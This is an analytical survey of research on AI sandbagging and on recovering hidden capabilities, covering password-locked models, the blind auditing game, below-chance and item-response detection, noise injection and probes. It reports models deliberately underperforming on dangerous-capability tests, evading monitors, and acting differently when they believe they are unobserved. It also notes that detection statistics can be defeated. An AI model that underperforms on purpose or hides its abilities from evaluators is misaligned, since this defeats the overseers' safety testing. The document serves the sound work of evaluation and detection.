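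A date-limited model may also fail to recognize gaps in its knowledge. When a user asked the 2024 version of DatedGPT about Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, the model made up a wrong answer. A test that rewards characters for saying "I don't know" would count this as a failure, even though the model did lack the knowledge.

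## Deliberate underperformance behind a weaker character

When language models play children or historical figures, they mostly reveal more than the character would know. But a model can also hide what it knows, and the tester then sees only a low score.

Deliberate underperformance matters most in tests of dangerous abilities. Before releasing a model, a developer may test how much it knows about making biological weapons or breaking into computers. Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, point out that evaluators take a low score on such a test as reassurance. That is a mistake if the model could have scored higher.

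### Four causes of the same score

Suppose a model that could correctly answer 90 of 100 questions about dangerous chemistry answers only 35. Somebody may have asked it to play a beginner. It may be continuing what looks like the work of a careless or ignorant writer, as Codex did when given buggy examples. The developer may have trained it to imitate a weaker model. Or it may be underperforming because it has read that a high score will lead to retraining or a restricted release.

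The last case is the only one in which the model's performance depends on what the score will lead to. In the other cases, a person may have a strategy even if the model doesn't. For example, a developer who wanted to get a dangerous model past a regulator could ask it to play a beginner or train it on a weaker model's answers.

A tester who suspects one of these causes can remove it and see whether the score rises, by dropping the request to play a beginner, replacing the sloppy prompt, or deleting the text about retraining. If the weakness comes from training, a better prompt may not help. However, the tester often has no particular cause in mind, and several can act together. For example, a model that expects a high score to have bad consequences might fail by playing a beginner.

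### Failing only the dangerous questions

In the founding study, *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted some models to underperform and trained others to do so. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues describe one of the prompts in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). It told the model to answer wrongly whenever a correct answer might provide dangerous information. The model did so, although it readily gave the correct answers under control instructions. Cacioli adds in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) that frontier models kept their general performance while failing the dangerous questions.

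Selective failure is harder to notice than general failure. A model that failed every test would look broken, and somebody would investigate. But if a model is good at ordinary chemistry and poor at dangerous chemistry, its developer might just have removed dangerous material from the training data.

On Cacioli's summary, the 2024 study also showed that a model or its handlers can shape evaluation scores arbitrarily. Gan and colleagues tested how precisely this works. They told Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer four-option questions at a given percentage of their ability. They also trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on the answers of a weaker one, Qwen3-1.7B. The training produced a change ΔW to the original weights W, which they multiplied by an adjustable factor:

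W′ = W + αΔW

When α is 0, the model is unchanged, and larger values make it weaker. Gan and colleagues chose α for each target using one half of the questions and tested the model on the other half.

| Requested share of normal score | Claude Opus 5, prompted | Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | Qwen3.5-4B, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 96.8% | 97.6% | 90.2% |
| 80% | 98.0% | 96.8% | 72.2% |
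| 60% | 98.0% | 91.6% | 55.9% |
| 40% | 22.4% | 12.8% | 35.6% |
| 30% | 5.2% | 1.2% | not tested |
| 20% | 1.2% | not tested | 23.7% |

The trained model came within about two points of the target scores of 80% and 60%, but could not go below 23.7%. The prompted models either hardly changed or failed far more often than requested. One possible reason is that a model answering one question at a time can't count its correct answers. To score 60%, it would have to fail each question with a probability of about 40%, but these models seem either to try on nearly every question or to deliberately fail nearly every one.

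So the claim that handlers can shape scores arbitrarily holds better for training than for prompting, at least on this test. A handler who only wants a low score doesn't need precision, but a prompted model can score so low that it reveals the deception.

### Scores below chance

On 100 questions with four options each, a test-taker who guesses will get 25 right on average. The standard deviation is

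√(100 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 4.3

A score of 12 is three standard deviations below the average. Guessing gives a score that low only about once in a thousand tests, so the test-taker probably recognised many of the right answers and avoided them.

The score even allows a rough estimate of how much the test-taker knew. Someone who knows k of the answers, avoids all of those and guesses on the rest should score

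(100 − k) / 4

A score of 12 gives k = 52. By the same calculation, Claude's deliberately low score of 1.2% implies that it knew about 95% of the answers, close to the 96.8% it scored when it was trying.

Psychologists use below-chance scores to identify people who fake a disability, such as memory loss. *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026) warns that such scores are rare even among people who are faking, so although a below-chance score is strong evidence of faking, its absence does little to rule faking out.

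The figure of 25 assumes that the right answers are spread evenly over the four letters. If they are not, somebody who always picks the same letter may score lower. Let p be the share of questions for which a given letter is right, and q the share for which the test-taker picks it. If the choices have nothing to do with the right answers, the expected score is

p_A q_A + p_B q_B + p_C q_C + p_D q_D

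This is a weighted average of the four values of p, so it can't be lower than the smallest of them. In the test by Gan and colleagues, the smallest was 23.7%, for the letter D. Somebody who ignored the content of the 250 questions would therefore get at least 59 right on average, but Claude and Gemini each got only 3 right.

Gan and colleagues call this a certificate that the model used the right answer in order to avoid it, but "not a proof of intent". Claude and Gemini were following the prompt. The certificate is also valid only if an ignorant test-taker's choices are unrelated to the right answers, which isn't always true. For example, a pupil who adds fractions by adding the numerators and adding the denominators would score close to zero on a multiple-choice test that always includes the resulting wrong answer. A tester should therefore check how genuinely weak test-takers do on the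 same questions. Here, six small models all scored at least 51%, so misconceptions are a very unlikely explanation for the 1.2% score.

A model that deliberately underperforms may also never score below chance. Cacioli told three small models to underperform deliberately and to answer as if they were much weaker. The models answered 500 questions in each of four subjects, with ten options per question, so guessing would give 10%. The lowest score by any model in any subject was 15.6%.

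Two of the three models, Qwen and Phi, mostly ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose option E or F for 58% of its answers, so its physics accuracy rose by 32.7 percentage points on questions where E was right. Llama favored these letters regardless of the right answer, so the below-chance test could not detect its underperformance, but counting how often it chose each letter would have revealed it.

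When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the option least likely to be correct, Qwen scored between 2.4% and 12.0% and Phi between 3.0% and 8.4%. The models could evidently avoid right answers, but telling them to "underperform" did not make them do so. Cacioli suggests that choosing the least likely option is a well-defined task, while underperforming can mean many things. The results for Claude and Gemini suggest that larger models may well interpret the word differently.

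### Imitating a weak test-taker

Checking for below-chance scores does not detect a model that imitates a weak test-taker well. A real beginner answers some questions from knowledge and guesses the rest, so normally scores at least as well as chance. A model that correctly predicts the beginner's answers gets the same score.

When Gan and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 to answer as a beginner student, it scored 32.0%, compared with 96.8% normally. Its answers were spread fairly evenly over the four letters, and its score was above the below-chance test's 23.7% limit, so neither a letter count nor that test would have raised suspicion. But the score was unrealistically low for a beginner, since even Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model that took the test, scored 51%.

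GPT-5.6's score fell sharply when Gan and colleagues described a person for it to play, but not when they described a level of performance. It still scored 97.6% when told to imitate a weak model or to answer at 40% of its ability. Describing a person had a much smaller effect on Qwen3.5-4B, which scored 83.5% as a beginner and 90.2% normally. The three small models Cacioli tested averaged 42% when told to answer as a struggling undergraduate, the same as without the instruction. Many small models may be too poor at playing weak characters to underperform in this way.

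A tester can also look at which questions the model fails. Real test-takers mostly fail the hard ones. Item response theory, which exam designers use, expresses this as

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and a is how sharply the question separates strong test-takers from weak ones. With a = 1, a test-taker of ability 0 has an 88% chance on an easy question with b = −2 and a 12% chance on a hard one with b = 2. Suppose a strong model gives wrong answers to half of all questions, chosen at random. Its overall score may be the same, but it will get about half of the questions right at both levels of difficulty.

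In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026), statistics of this kind detected models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed uniformly. Comparing such a model's results with its own honest results does show an apparent drop in ability, but a tester examining a new model has no honest results for comparison.

The trained Qwen shows that a model can match a weaker model's score and still fail differently. The table compares the real weaker model with Qwen's imitation of it at the setting where their scores were closest.

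| | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3.5-4B, imitating it |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 73.4% | 75.3% |
| Easy questions | 83.3% | 78.2% |
| Medium questions | 86.7% | 79.7% |
| Hard questions | 15.2% | 41.4% |
| Share of answers with the most common letter | 28% | 46% |

The imitation failed too many easy questions and too few hard ones, and it chose D far too often. When Gan and colleagues weakened it further, the share of D rose to more than 90%, although the weaker model's answers had been spread almost evenly. They think a small change in the weights can easily lower the score by raising the probability of a single letter. Two Llama models trained in the same way favoured A.

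However, the individual mistakes looked normal, and a tester who read the answers one by one would probably have noticed nothing unusual. Two people sorted the errors into types, such as a wrong method or a slip in calculation, without knowing which model had made them. On the reasoning questions, the mix of errors was almost identical for the weak model and the imitation.

The imitation was better in a task that had no answer letter to favour. When the model had to write structured commands for other programs, its errors and its results on easy and hard items closely resembled the weaker model's. This result comes only from the Qwen family. A repeat with Llama was inconclusive because the weaker Llama could barely do the task. Gan and colleagues also found that someone who knows which statistics a tester checks can remove most of the telltale pattern. Unusual answer patterns are therefore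 good evidence of underperformance, but their absence is poor evidence of honesty.

### Whether obeying an instruction counts

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare research on scheming AI with 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. They argue that researchers may be prompting the behaviour they hope to detect, just as some trainers unknowingly cued their apes. The models in the 2024 sandbagging study underperformed because someone had instructed or trained them to. That fits the ordinary explanation that "AI models tend to follow user instructions where possible", which would worry governments much less.

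Whether the criticism holds depends on what the study is meant to show. Summerfield and colleagues themselves distinguish capability, whether a model can do something, from propensity, whether it tends to. Testing a model instructed to underperform can show that selective failure is possible. This is enough to cast doubt on a low score reported by a developer with a reason to cheat, since the developer could give the same instruction. But it doesn't show that any model would underperform without being instructed to, so the criticism seems right on that point.

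Some experiments leave out the instruction. Summerfield and colleagues describe one from *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave a model the goal of advancing mathematical research and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than 50% of the answers right. The model did worse than it did without this information, and its written reasoning mentioned the need to underperform.

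Here the model had to work out for itself that failing would serve the goal, but the researchers had supplied both the goal and the threat to it, which made failing the test an obvious solution. Summerfield and colleagues argue that in such experiments the story told about the model's behaviour is often more alarming than the behaviour itself. A model told to recommend one dessert and then informed that another is better might also waver between them, and nobody would call that scheming. They think researchers need a theory of how a model chooses between conflicting goals to tell whether it is scheming or following instructions, and no such theory exists yet.

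*In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that models with no training in deception underperformed in response to cues about an evaluation's consequences. Prompts developed on simple arithmetic had the same effect on more complex reasoning. The researchers found these prompts through an adversarial search designed to maximize underperformance, so the result shows that such contexts exist but provides little evidence of how often a model would meet one in an ordinary test.

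*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) looked at whether a model believes in the consequences of performing well. They gave Kimi K2.6, a large open-weight model, ordinary questions about analysing data. In one condition, each question came with a note saying that evaluators would treat good performance as a sign that the model could sabotage research. Kimi underperformed on 43% of the questions with the note and on none of those without it.

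Kimi's written reasoning often included doubts that the note was genuine. When it did, Kimi underperformed about 6% of the time, compared with about 95% when it accepted the note. Haroen and colleagues then fine-tuned Kimi on invented documents that described the evaluation and its consequences as real. The fine-tuned model underperformed on 96% of the questions with the note and still on none without it.

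Haroen and colleagues prompted Kimi to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it, so the experiment doesn't fully answer the criticism. Obedience could explain why Kimi was willing to fail at all, but it doesn't easily explain the rise from 43% to 96%, because the fine-tuning added no new instruction to the prompt. Kimi's performance changed with how far it treated the consequences as real. This dependence on consequences distinguishes strategic underperformance from playing a weak character.

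Haroen and colleagues also tested a version of OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B that researchers at Redwood Research had trained to seek reward. The prompt gave it no goal to pursue, so its inclination came from its weights. In a scenario where honesty could lose a sale, fine-tuning this model to believe that nobody was monitoring raised its rate of withholding information from 9% to 33%. The ordinary GPT OSS showed no such effect. The experiment measured honesty towards a customer, so it is only indirect evidence about test scores.

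The researchers had first looked for a model that needed no such preparation. They placed 13 open-weight reasoning models in scenarios with a threat, such as being shut down, and an opportunity to avoid it by misbehaving. None reliably behaved well just because it suspected it was being watched. Most either refused to misbehave, citing honesty, or misbehaved while writing that the scenario was a test. So there is little evidence that today's open models hide their inclinations of their own accord. But the search covered only simple, recognisable tests and relied on the models' written reasoning to determine why they acted as they did.

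### What developers reported in 2026

Developers have similar difficulties with their own models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that, in adversarial tests that pushed the model to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors detecting it. This finding is evidence only of Astra's capability to underperform undetected, not its propensity to do so. OpenAI adds that Astra is less likely overall than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to violate safety restrictions.

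OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) concedes that a model's actions alone don't conclusively show whether it did poorly on purpose or lacked the ability to do better. The model's written reasoning could help settle this, but Astra tends to write shorter reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined Astra before its release. In 41.1% of samples at one of the higher reasoning settings, Astra mentioned that it was being tested, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. Because of this, and because it had only three days for its tests, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about how Astra would behave elsewhere. A model that recognises a test may not change its behaviour, but testers can't assume this.

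Anthropic searched for sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6 by having a model grade 1,000 random transcripts from its tests of dangerous abilities. Zvi Mowshowitz, in his newsletter post *Claude Opus 4.6*, objects that this relies on a model writing in its visible reasoning that it is hiding something. By his account, Anthropic considers a model unlikely to sandbag without ever writing this, but does not assume it would do so every time.

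Simple arithmetic supports Anthropic up to a point. Suppose a model underperformed in 500 of the transcripts and mentioned it in only 1% of those. The chance of at least one mention would be

1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3%

This assumes that each transcript has an independent chance of containing a slip and that the grader notices it. If a model had learned never to mention the subject, a larger sample would not help. The forecasting models that used later events but seldom mentioned them already come close to this, although nobody had trained them to hide what they knew. So Mowshowitz's worry that the method will stop working when it matters most seems reasonable.

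### Whether the character or the model intends to fail

Summerfield and colleagues compare a language model to an accomplished actor. We can't infer what an actor wants from playing a character who is willing to lock up dissidents. They also question whether a model can be said to pretend, since pretending normally requires an identity of one's own behind the assumed one. On this view, the intention to fail belongs at most to the character the prompt created, such as the Kimi character with a goal to protect.

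A score of 35 from a model that could get 90 is an equally misleading estimate of the model's ability whether a character, the model or nobody intended it. But who intended it matters when an evaluator has to predict how the model will behave under other prompts and decide what to do about the low score.

If only one character underperforms, the evaluator can change the prompt and test a different character. The remaining danger is that a user might call up the underperforming character later. If the model underperforms as almost any character whenever a high score has bad consequences, changing the prompt won't help much. The evaluator would then have reason to distrust the model's other results, including those from honesty tests, where the model might also benefit from a particular score.

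Testing how widely the underperformance occurs can therefore help identify whose intention it is. A researcher could give the same test to a model as the default assistant, as an expert and as a beginner, with and without a warning about the consequences of a high score. If the warning lowered only one character's score, it would be natural to attribute the strategy to that character. If it lowered the assistant's and the expert's scores by similar amounts, the cause would more likely be something in the weights that the characters share. The beginner's score would be harder to interpret because it might already be low without the warning.

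The actor analogy is weakest for the default assistant. Actors go back to being themselves when they leave the stage, but companies deploy the same assistant to users every day. If that assistant regularly underperforms when it expects restrictions, it helps an evaluator little to learn that the underlying network could play a more honest character.

An evaluator may also need to know whether a person arranged the low score. If the developer trained the model on a weaker model's answers to avoid regulation, the regulator has to deal with the developer. If the model scored low only because the prompt looked like a beginner's work, nobody has done anything wrong, and the evaluator can improve the prompt and repeat the test.

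## Recovering ability that a model does not show

A tester who suspects that a prompt is keeping a model from showing an ability can change the prompt and repeat the test. Knowing when to stop is harder, because a model that still fails after a hundred prompts may lack the ability or may succeed with the next prompt.

### From a character's score to the model's ability

A test measures one character under one prompt, and the same model may produce a more capable character under another. A pass shows that the model has the ability, unless it came from luck or help in the prompt. If the character fails, the model may still have the ability, but this becomes less likely the more thoroughly the evaluator tries other ways to get a better performance without success.

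Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, similarly distinguish between abilities that a model *exhibits* and abilities that it *possesses*. A model exhibits an ability if it does the task well, and whether it does may depend heavily on the prompt. It possesses the ability if it does the task well under some reasonable prompt. A reasonable prompt could tell the model to imitate a professional translator, but it could not include a French–English dictionary, which would supply much of the ability being tested. An ability that the model possesses is *hidden* from an evaluator who doesn't know a reasonable prompt that works.

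Suppose an evaluator writes 300 prompts and the model fails under all of them. If 1% of such prompts worked, the chance of missing them all would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

The evaluator can then be fairly confident that fewer than 1% of such prompts work. But if one in a thousand works, users who try 3,000 have a 95% chance of finding one that works, and they can share it. The calculation also covers only prompts like those the evaluator wrote, so a kind of prompt the evaluator never thought of might work every time.

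When a model fails a test of dangerous abilities, the failure is evidence only that people with about the same skill, time and access as the evaluators are unlikely to get dangerous help from it. Whether that is enough depends on who will use the model. If customers can fine-tune it or download its weights, the evaluators need to fine-tune it too, because training may bring out abilities that no prompt does. They should also test it with the tools and agent software that users will have. A low score from only a few prompts is a poor reason to release a model with fewer safeguards.

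### Models locked with a password

To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model that they know can do better than it shows. Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned models to give a strong model's answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it didn't. The usual password was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" The researchers could measure the hidden ability with the password, then try to recover it without the password.

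The tasks were writing programs, solving math problems, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. The locked models had about 7 billion parameters and usually imitated a model with 1 billion.

Fine-tuning on correct answers worked best. For tasks with long answers, a single demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU needed a few hundred, perhaps because its answers are single letters, which give the model less information and are easier to memorise. Demonstrations from one area of mathematics recovered the hidden performance in the others, even when each area had its own password.

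The method worked less well on the code explanations. Models trained on reference explanations stayed far below the level they reached with the password, however many examples they got. Training on explanations from the strong model they had originally copied restored almost all of their ability, but an evaluator wouldn't normally have those explanations.

When the locked models were trained on demonstrations from Llama 7B, which often made mistakes, they became better than Llama but often stayed far below their hidden level of ability. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous abilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude. Their result weakens the conclusions such a test can support.

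If nobody can write good demonstrations but somebody can recognise good answers, an evaluator can use reinforcement learning. In one version, the locked model answered 640 problems, the researchers kept 64 of the best answers, trained the model on them, and repeated the process. This recovered most of the hidden performance on programming and code explanations. It worked less well in mathematics, because the model was imitating a very weak source and produced few correct solutions to reinforce. A model could also resist reinforcement learning by withholding good answers during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models that did this successfully.

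These failures matter most for abilities beyond the human level, where nobody may be able to write a correct demonstration.

Fine-tuning might produce only a superficial lock that further fine-tuning easily removes. To test this, Greenblatt and colleagues trained very small models from scratch on a toy task, with the lock present from the start. These models also recovered the hidden ability, though they needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models locked by fine-tuning.

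*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) tested elicitation on similar models. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that this earlier study also found that training on a few examples recovered hidden abilities.

### A blind test with five models

In these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding something. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, set up a game in which the evaluators did not know this. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, and a blue team of the same size had to work out which ones were underperforming and on which tests.

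The red team used password locks as a stand-in for sandbagging. To count as a sandbagger, a model had to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some test with its password than without it. The other models had to perform about as well as the models they were made from, but the red team could give them odd habits to mislead the blue team. The blue team had Llama 3.1 8B, which they knew to be honest, for comparison.

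The table shows how likely the blue team thought each model was to be sandbagging, before and after the team was allowed to train the models.

| Model | What the red team had done | Sandbagging? | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Made Llama 3.3 70B imitate Llama 3.1 8B on most tests | Yes | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Made Llama 3.3 70B do the same on hacking tasks only | Yes | 93% | 49% |
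| Baobab | Taught it to overuse double negatives | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Taught it to switch languages while reasoning | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Added layers that do nothing to Llama 3.1 8B | No | 95% | 95% |

The blue team was right about one model after the 160-hour first phase, and about two after another 80 hours with training. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. At the end of the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". It suspected Yew most, but Yew was the honest comparison model in disguise. The team had expected a model of Yew's apparent size to do better.

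Reading the models' answers did not expose Cedar because its mistakes were the ordinary mistakes of a weaker model. The red team had trained Cedar to match Llama 3.1 8B's probabilities for every possible next token, and Cedar imitated that model even on tests outside its training. An automated reader also flagged the honest model Baobab as suspicious because it scored close to 50% on a set of very hard science questions. In an easier practice round, the blue team had caught one of two sandbaggers by reading transcripts. Both sandbaggers had learned from a model told to underperform, and one sometimes made obviously deliberate mistakes.

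Changing the prompt worked no better. The blue team tried worked examples and 16 other system prompts, including Bible verses, expecting only a sandbagger to improve much. But honest models often improved as much as sandbaggers, sometimes after prompts that had nothing to do with the task. Cedar improved less than Yew. Trying more prompts might eventually have recovered Cedar's ability, but in this test the size of an improvement didn't show whether a model was sandbagging.

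The blue team also trained probes to recognise deception, using activations from a model told to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probes gave high readings for Cedar on many tests, but they also reacted to Baobab's double negatives, as the red team had hoped, and they failed on Oak. The blue team had no good way to tell which readings to trust, so it largely ignored the probes, although no other method had pointed to Cedar.

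In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned the models on a single example, a Claude model's correct solution to a question from the test. This raised Cedar's scores above the level it reached with its password. The team ran out of time to do the same for Oak on the hacking tasks. When the researchers tried it after the game, Oak improved by 35 percentage points.

Honest models sometimes improved too. Baobab, for example, gained 10 points on the science questions, so the blue team still suspected it. The procedure probably inflated such gains, because the team trained for many rounds on the one example and kept the version that did best on the test.

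Neither of two less demanding kinds of training helped both models. Training on examples from other tasks helped Cedar, which underperformed on most tests, but not Oak, which already performed as well as it could on those tasks. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests helped neither, although it had worked in *The Elicitation Game*. Taylor and colleagues suggest this is because earlier studies often used requests closer to the subject of the test.

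They recommend that developers train models on correct examples from the test itself, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. Removing underperformance is easier than detecting it, because an evaluator who only wants the best score doesn't need to know why earlier scores were low. This seems right for deciding on safeguards, but the developer still won't know whether the model has been deceiving its evaluators, which might affect how far to trust it elsewhere.

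The game had only one blue team and, in its main round, two sandbaggers, both based on the same Llama model. Taylor and colleagues warn that models with a learned lock may be easier to unlock than models that underperform for reasons of their own. A model that underperforms for its own reasons could perform well whenever it recognised that it was in training, and underperform elsewhere. But it might have to reason in writing about when to fail, which would make it easier to catch. The tests also had clear right answers, whereas for open-ended research nobody may be able to provide a good answer to train on.

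### Adding noise to the weights

Fine-tuning requires good examples for every subject. In *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024) instead added small random numbers to a model's weights, which requires no examples. This normally makes a model worse, but in a sandbagger it may disrupt the underperformance before it damages the underlying ability much.

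One test for deliberate underperformance divides a model's best score at any noise level by its score without noise. For models that were trying to do well, this ratio was between 1.00 and 1.14. When the same models were told to underperform, the ratio was higher in all 17 combinations of model and test in the main experiment. A simple classifier using only this ratio told the two groups apart 96% of the time. In another setting, Mistral Large got 66.6% of 30 arithmetic problems right after coming across a note that a high score would prevent its deployment. Some versions of the model with added noise got all 30 right.

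A high ratio can occur without any recovered ability. Phi-3-medium's score on a multiple-choice science test rose tenfold, so it must have started below 10%. Noise that made the model answer at random would have raised its score to about 25%. Random answering can't explain the gains on arithmetic problems, where the model had to write out the answer.

When Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this method on their models after the game, the average ratio was 1.09 on tests where the models were sandbagging and 1.04 where they were not. The difference was too small and inconsistent to identify sandbagging models reliably. Noise may work better against sandbagging caused by an instruction in the prompt than against sandbagging trained into the weights.

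### Right answers that a model ranks first but never gives

A model may also contain information that it fails to express even when nobody has trained or told it to underperform. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such information by measuring how models rank possible answers. They pair every right answer to a question with every plausible wrong one, and define the model's knowledge as

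K = pairs in which the right answer gets the higher score / all pairs

How much a model appears to know depends on how its answers are scored. An external score uses only the model's token probabilities, such as the probability that it would give the answer, or that it would reply "True" when asked whether the answer is correct. An internal score comes from a probe on the model's activations. If the internal score ranks correct answers above incorrect ones more reliably than every external score does, the model has *hidden knowledge*.

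One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and its probabilities ranked the right answer higher in only three pairs. The model got five pairs right when asked to judge each answer, and the probe got all eight right.

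Gekhman and colleagues tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. The internal score was always higher than the best external score, by a relative average of 40% (equivalent to K rising from 0.50 to 0.70, for example). The difference was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama, so models vary in how much of their knowledge they express.

In one study, none of the 1,000 answers sampled from a model was correct for 56% of the questions. The researchers then added the right answer to the list. For 9% of all questions, a probe of the model's activations ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. Sampling a model a thousand times can therefore miss information that a probe can find in its activations. *LLMs Know More than They Show* (Orgad, 2025) likewise reports that a model may encode the right answer and still consistently give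 a wrong one.

The probe was trained on examples, so it might have learned the facts from them instead of finding them in the model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by training it on different questions from those in the test and checking that the training questions did not reveal the test answers. They used mainly questions that the model could already answer, so that the probe would learn how activations differ between right and wrong answers. The probe is also unlikely to have succeeded just by preferring answers the model would rarely give, because the right answers in its training were the model's first choices and the wrong ones came from sampling at a high temperature.

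Still, recognising an answer is easier than producing it. Many people who can't remember who wrote a novel could pick the name from a list. Using the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Adding the right answer to the list raised it to 32.0%, but a user who doesn't know the answer can't add it. Evaluators can treat this kind of knowledge as a warning that a better method might one day bring it out, but it is weaker evidence of what users can get from the model now.

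### Whether training reveals a skill or teaches it

If a model does better after training, the training may have taught it the skill. Something like this happened in the auditing game, where one test was tic-tac-toe against a program that always played the same way. After training on one successful game, most models, including honest ones, could repeat its moves and scored close to 100%.

Oak's result on the hacking tasks is less clear. Its password raised its score by 13 percentage points, but training raised it by 35. Even if training removed the lock completely, about 22 points of that gain came from something else. The example may have taught Oak a new method, or shown it how to use skills it already had but didn't use even with the password. An evaluator who assumed Oak was hiding all 35 points would have badly overestimated how much it was hiding.

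Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, propose to draw the line at what the model could practically produce before training, given a limited number of attempts. If training only makes such answers more frequent, it is elicitation. If it brings new answers within reach, it is creation. A large improvement doesn't settle which of the two happened. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and the ideal result is

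new probability ∝ old probability × e^(R/β)

where R is the reward for an answer and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, and β is 0.1. Training then multiplies the odds of a right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and the model succeeds about 96% of the time. It looks like a new skill, but anyone who had sampled a few thousand answers beforehand would have seen the model succeed.

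Li and Liu's criterion depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows, and it conflicts with the definition in *Inside-Out*. Suppose a model never gave the right answer in 1,000 attempts, although the probe ranked that answer first, and training then made the model give it. Li and Liu might call this creation, while Gekhman and colleagues would say the model already had the knowledge. Both could be right, since training might create the ability to state a fact that the weights already contained.

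Another approach is to measure how much the model had to learn. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that a model with a latent skill and one with no skill can start with the same score. They add up how much worse the model does on each new training example than it will do at the end:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − L)

Here ℓᵢ is the penalty on example i just before the model trains on it, and L is the trained model's average penalty on new examples. Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, for a penalty of 1 bit each, and both end at 0.1 bits. The first reaches 0.1 bits after two questions, so its total is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 bits. The second improves steadily over 100 questions, with an average penalty of 0.55 bits, so its total is 100 × 0.45 = 45 bits. The first model probably had the skill already and needed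 only a hint about what to do.

A small total is not proof, however, because one training example can sometimes settle which rule applies, and a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the answer format. Donoway and colleagues show both effects in toy cases. Their paper also gives definitions and proofs, but leaves measurements on real models to a companion paper.

Controls can help to show whether training recovered an ability the model already had or taught it a new one. The simplest is to train on very few examples and test on different problems. Training on one worked solution restored most of a locked model's performance in mathematics. One solution can't contain the methods needed for thousands of other problems, so the model must have had nearly all of that skill already.

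An evaluator can also train the model on bad answers. Greenblatt and colleagues gave locked models more answers from the weak model they were already imitating, and accuracy rose slightly on two of the four tasks. These answers were no better than those the models already produced, so the training must have weakened the lock without teaching the skill. The effect was too small to explain most of the improvement from good demonstrations.

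Another control is to give the same training to a model known to lack the skill. If it improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill. The blue team used Llama 3.1 8B in roughly this way, and one example raised its score on some reasoning tasks by 10 points. But even an honest model may have skills it doesn't normally show. For the most capable models, there may also be no comparable model without the skill.

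Changes that contain no information about the task avoid the problem. A model can't learn arithmetic from random noise, and Karvonen's skill vector couldn't specify which move the chess network should play.

Whether training revealed an ability or added it sometimes matters little for decisions about safeguards. If one example is enough to make a model useful for building a weapon, anyone who has such an example and can fine-tune the model is a risk either way. The distinction matters more when users can only write prompts, since they may never reach an ability that training had to add. It also matters before anyone accuses a model or its developer of sandbagging, because a higher score after training is no evidence that either of them held the ability back.

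### When the character is the subject of the test

Some tests measure what the character could do, and leakage of the model's own knowledge makes their scores too high. For example, a simulated pupil may answer correctly after a lesson from a tutoring program only because the model already knew the answer. The program's developer would then overestimate how well it teaches.

The same mistake could affect a test of dangerous abilities. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a set of laboratory instructions would let a beginner make a toxin, and saves money by having a model play the beginner instead of recruiting people. If the model fills in a missing step, the test shows that the model can follow the instructions, but a real beginner might fail. Better prompts and further training would make the estimate worse, because they bring out more of the model's skill. The developer needs real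 beginners for comparison, or at least a version of the instructions with a deliberate error that only an expert would catch.
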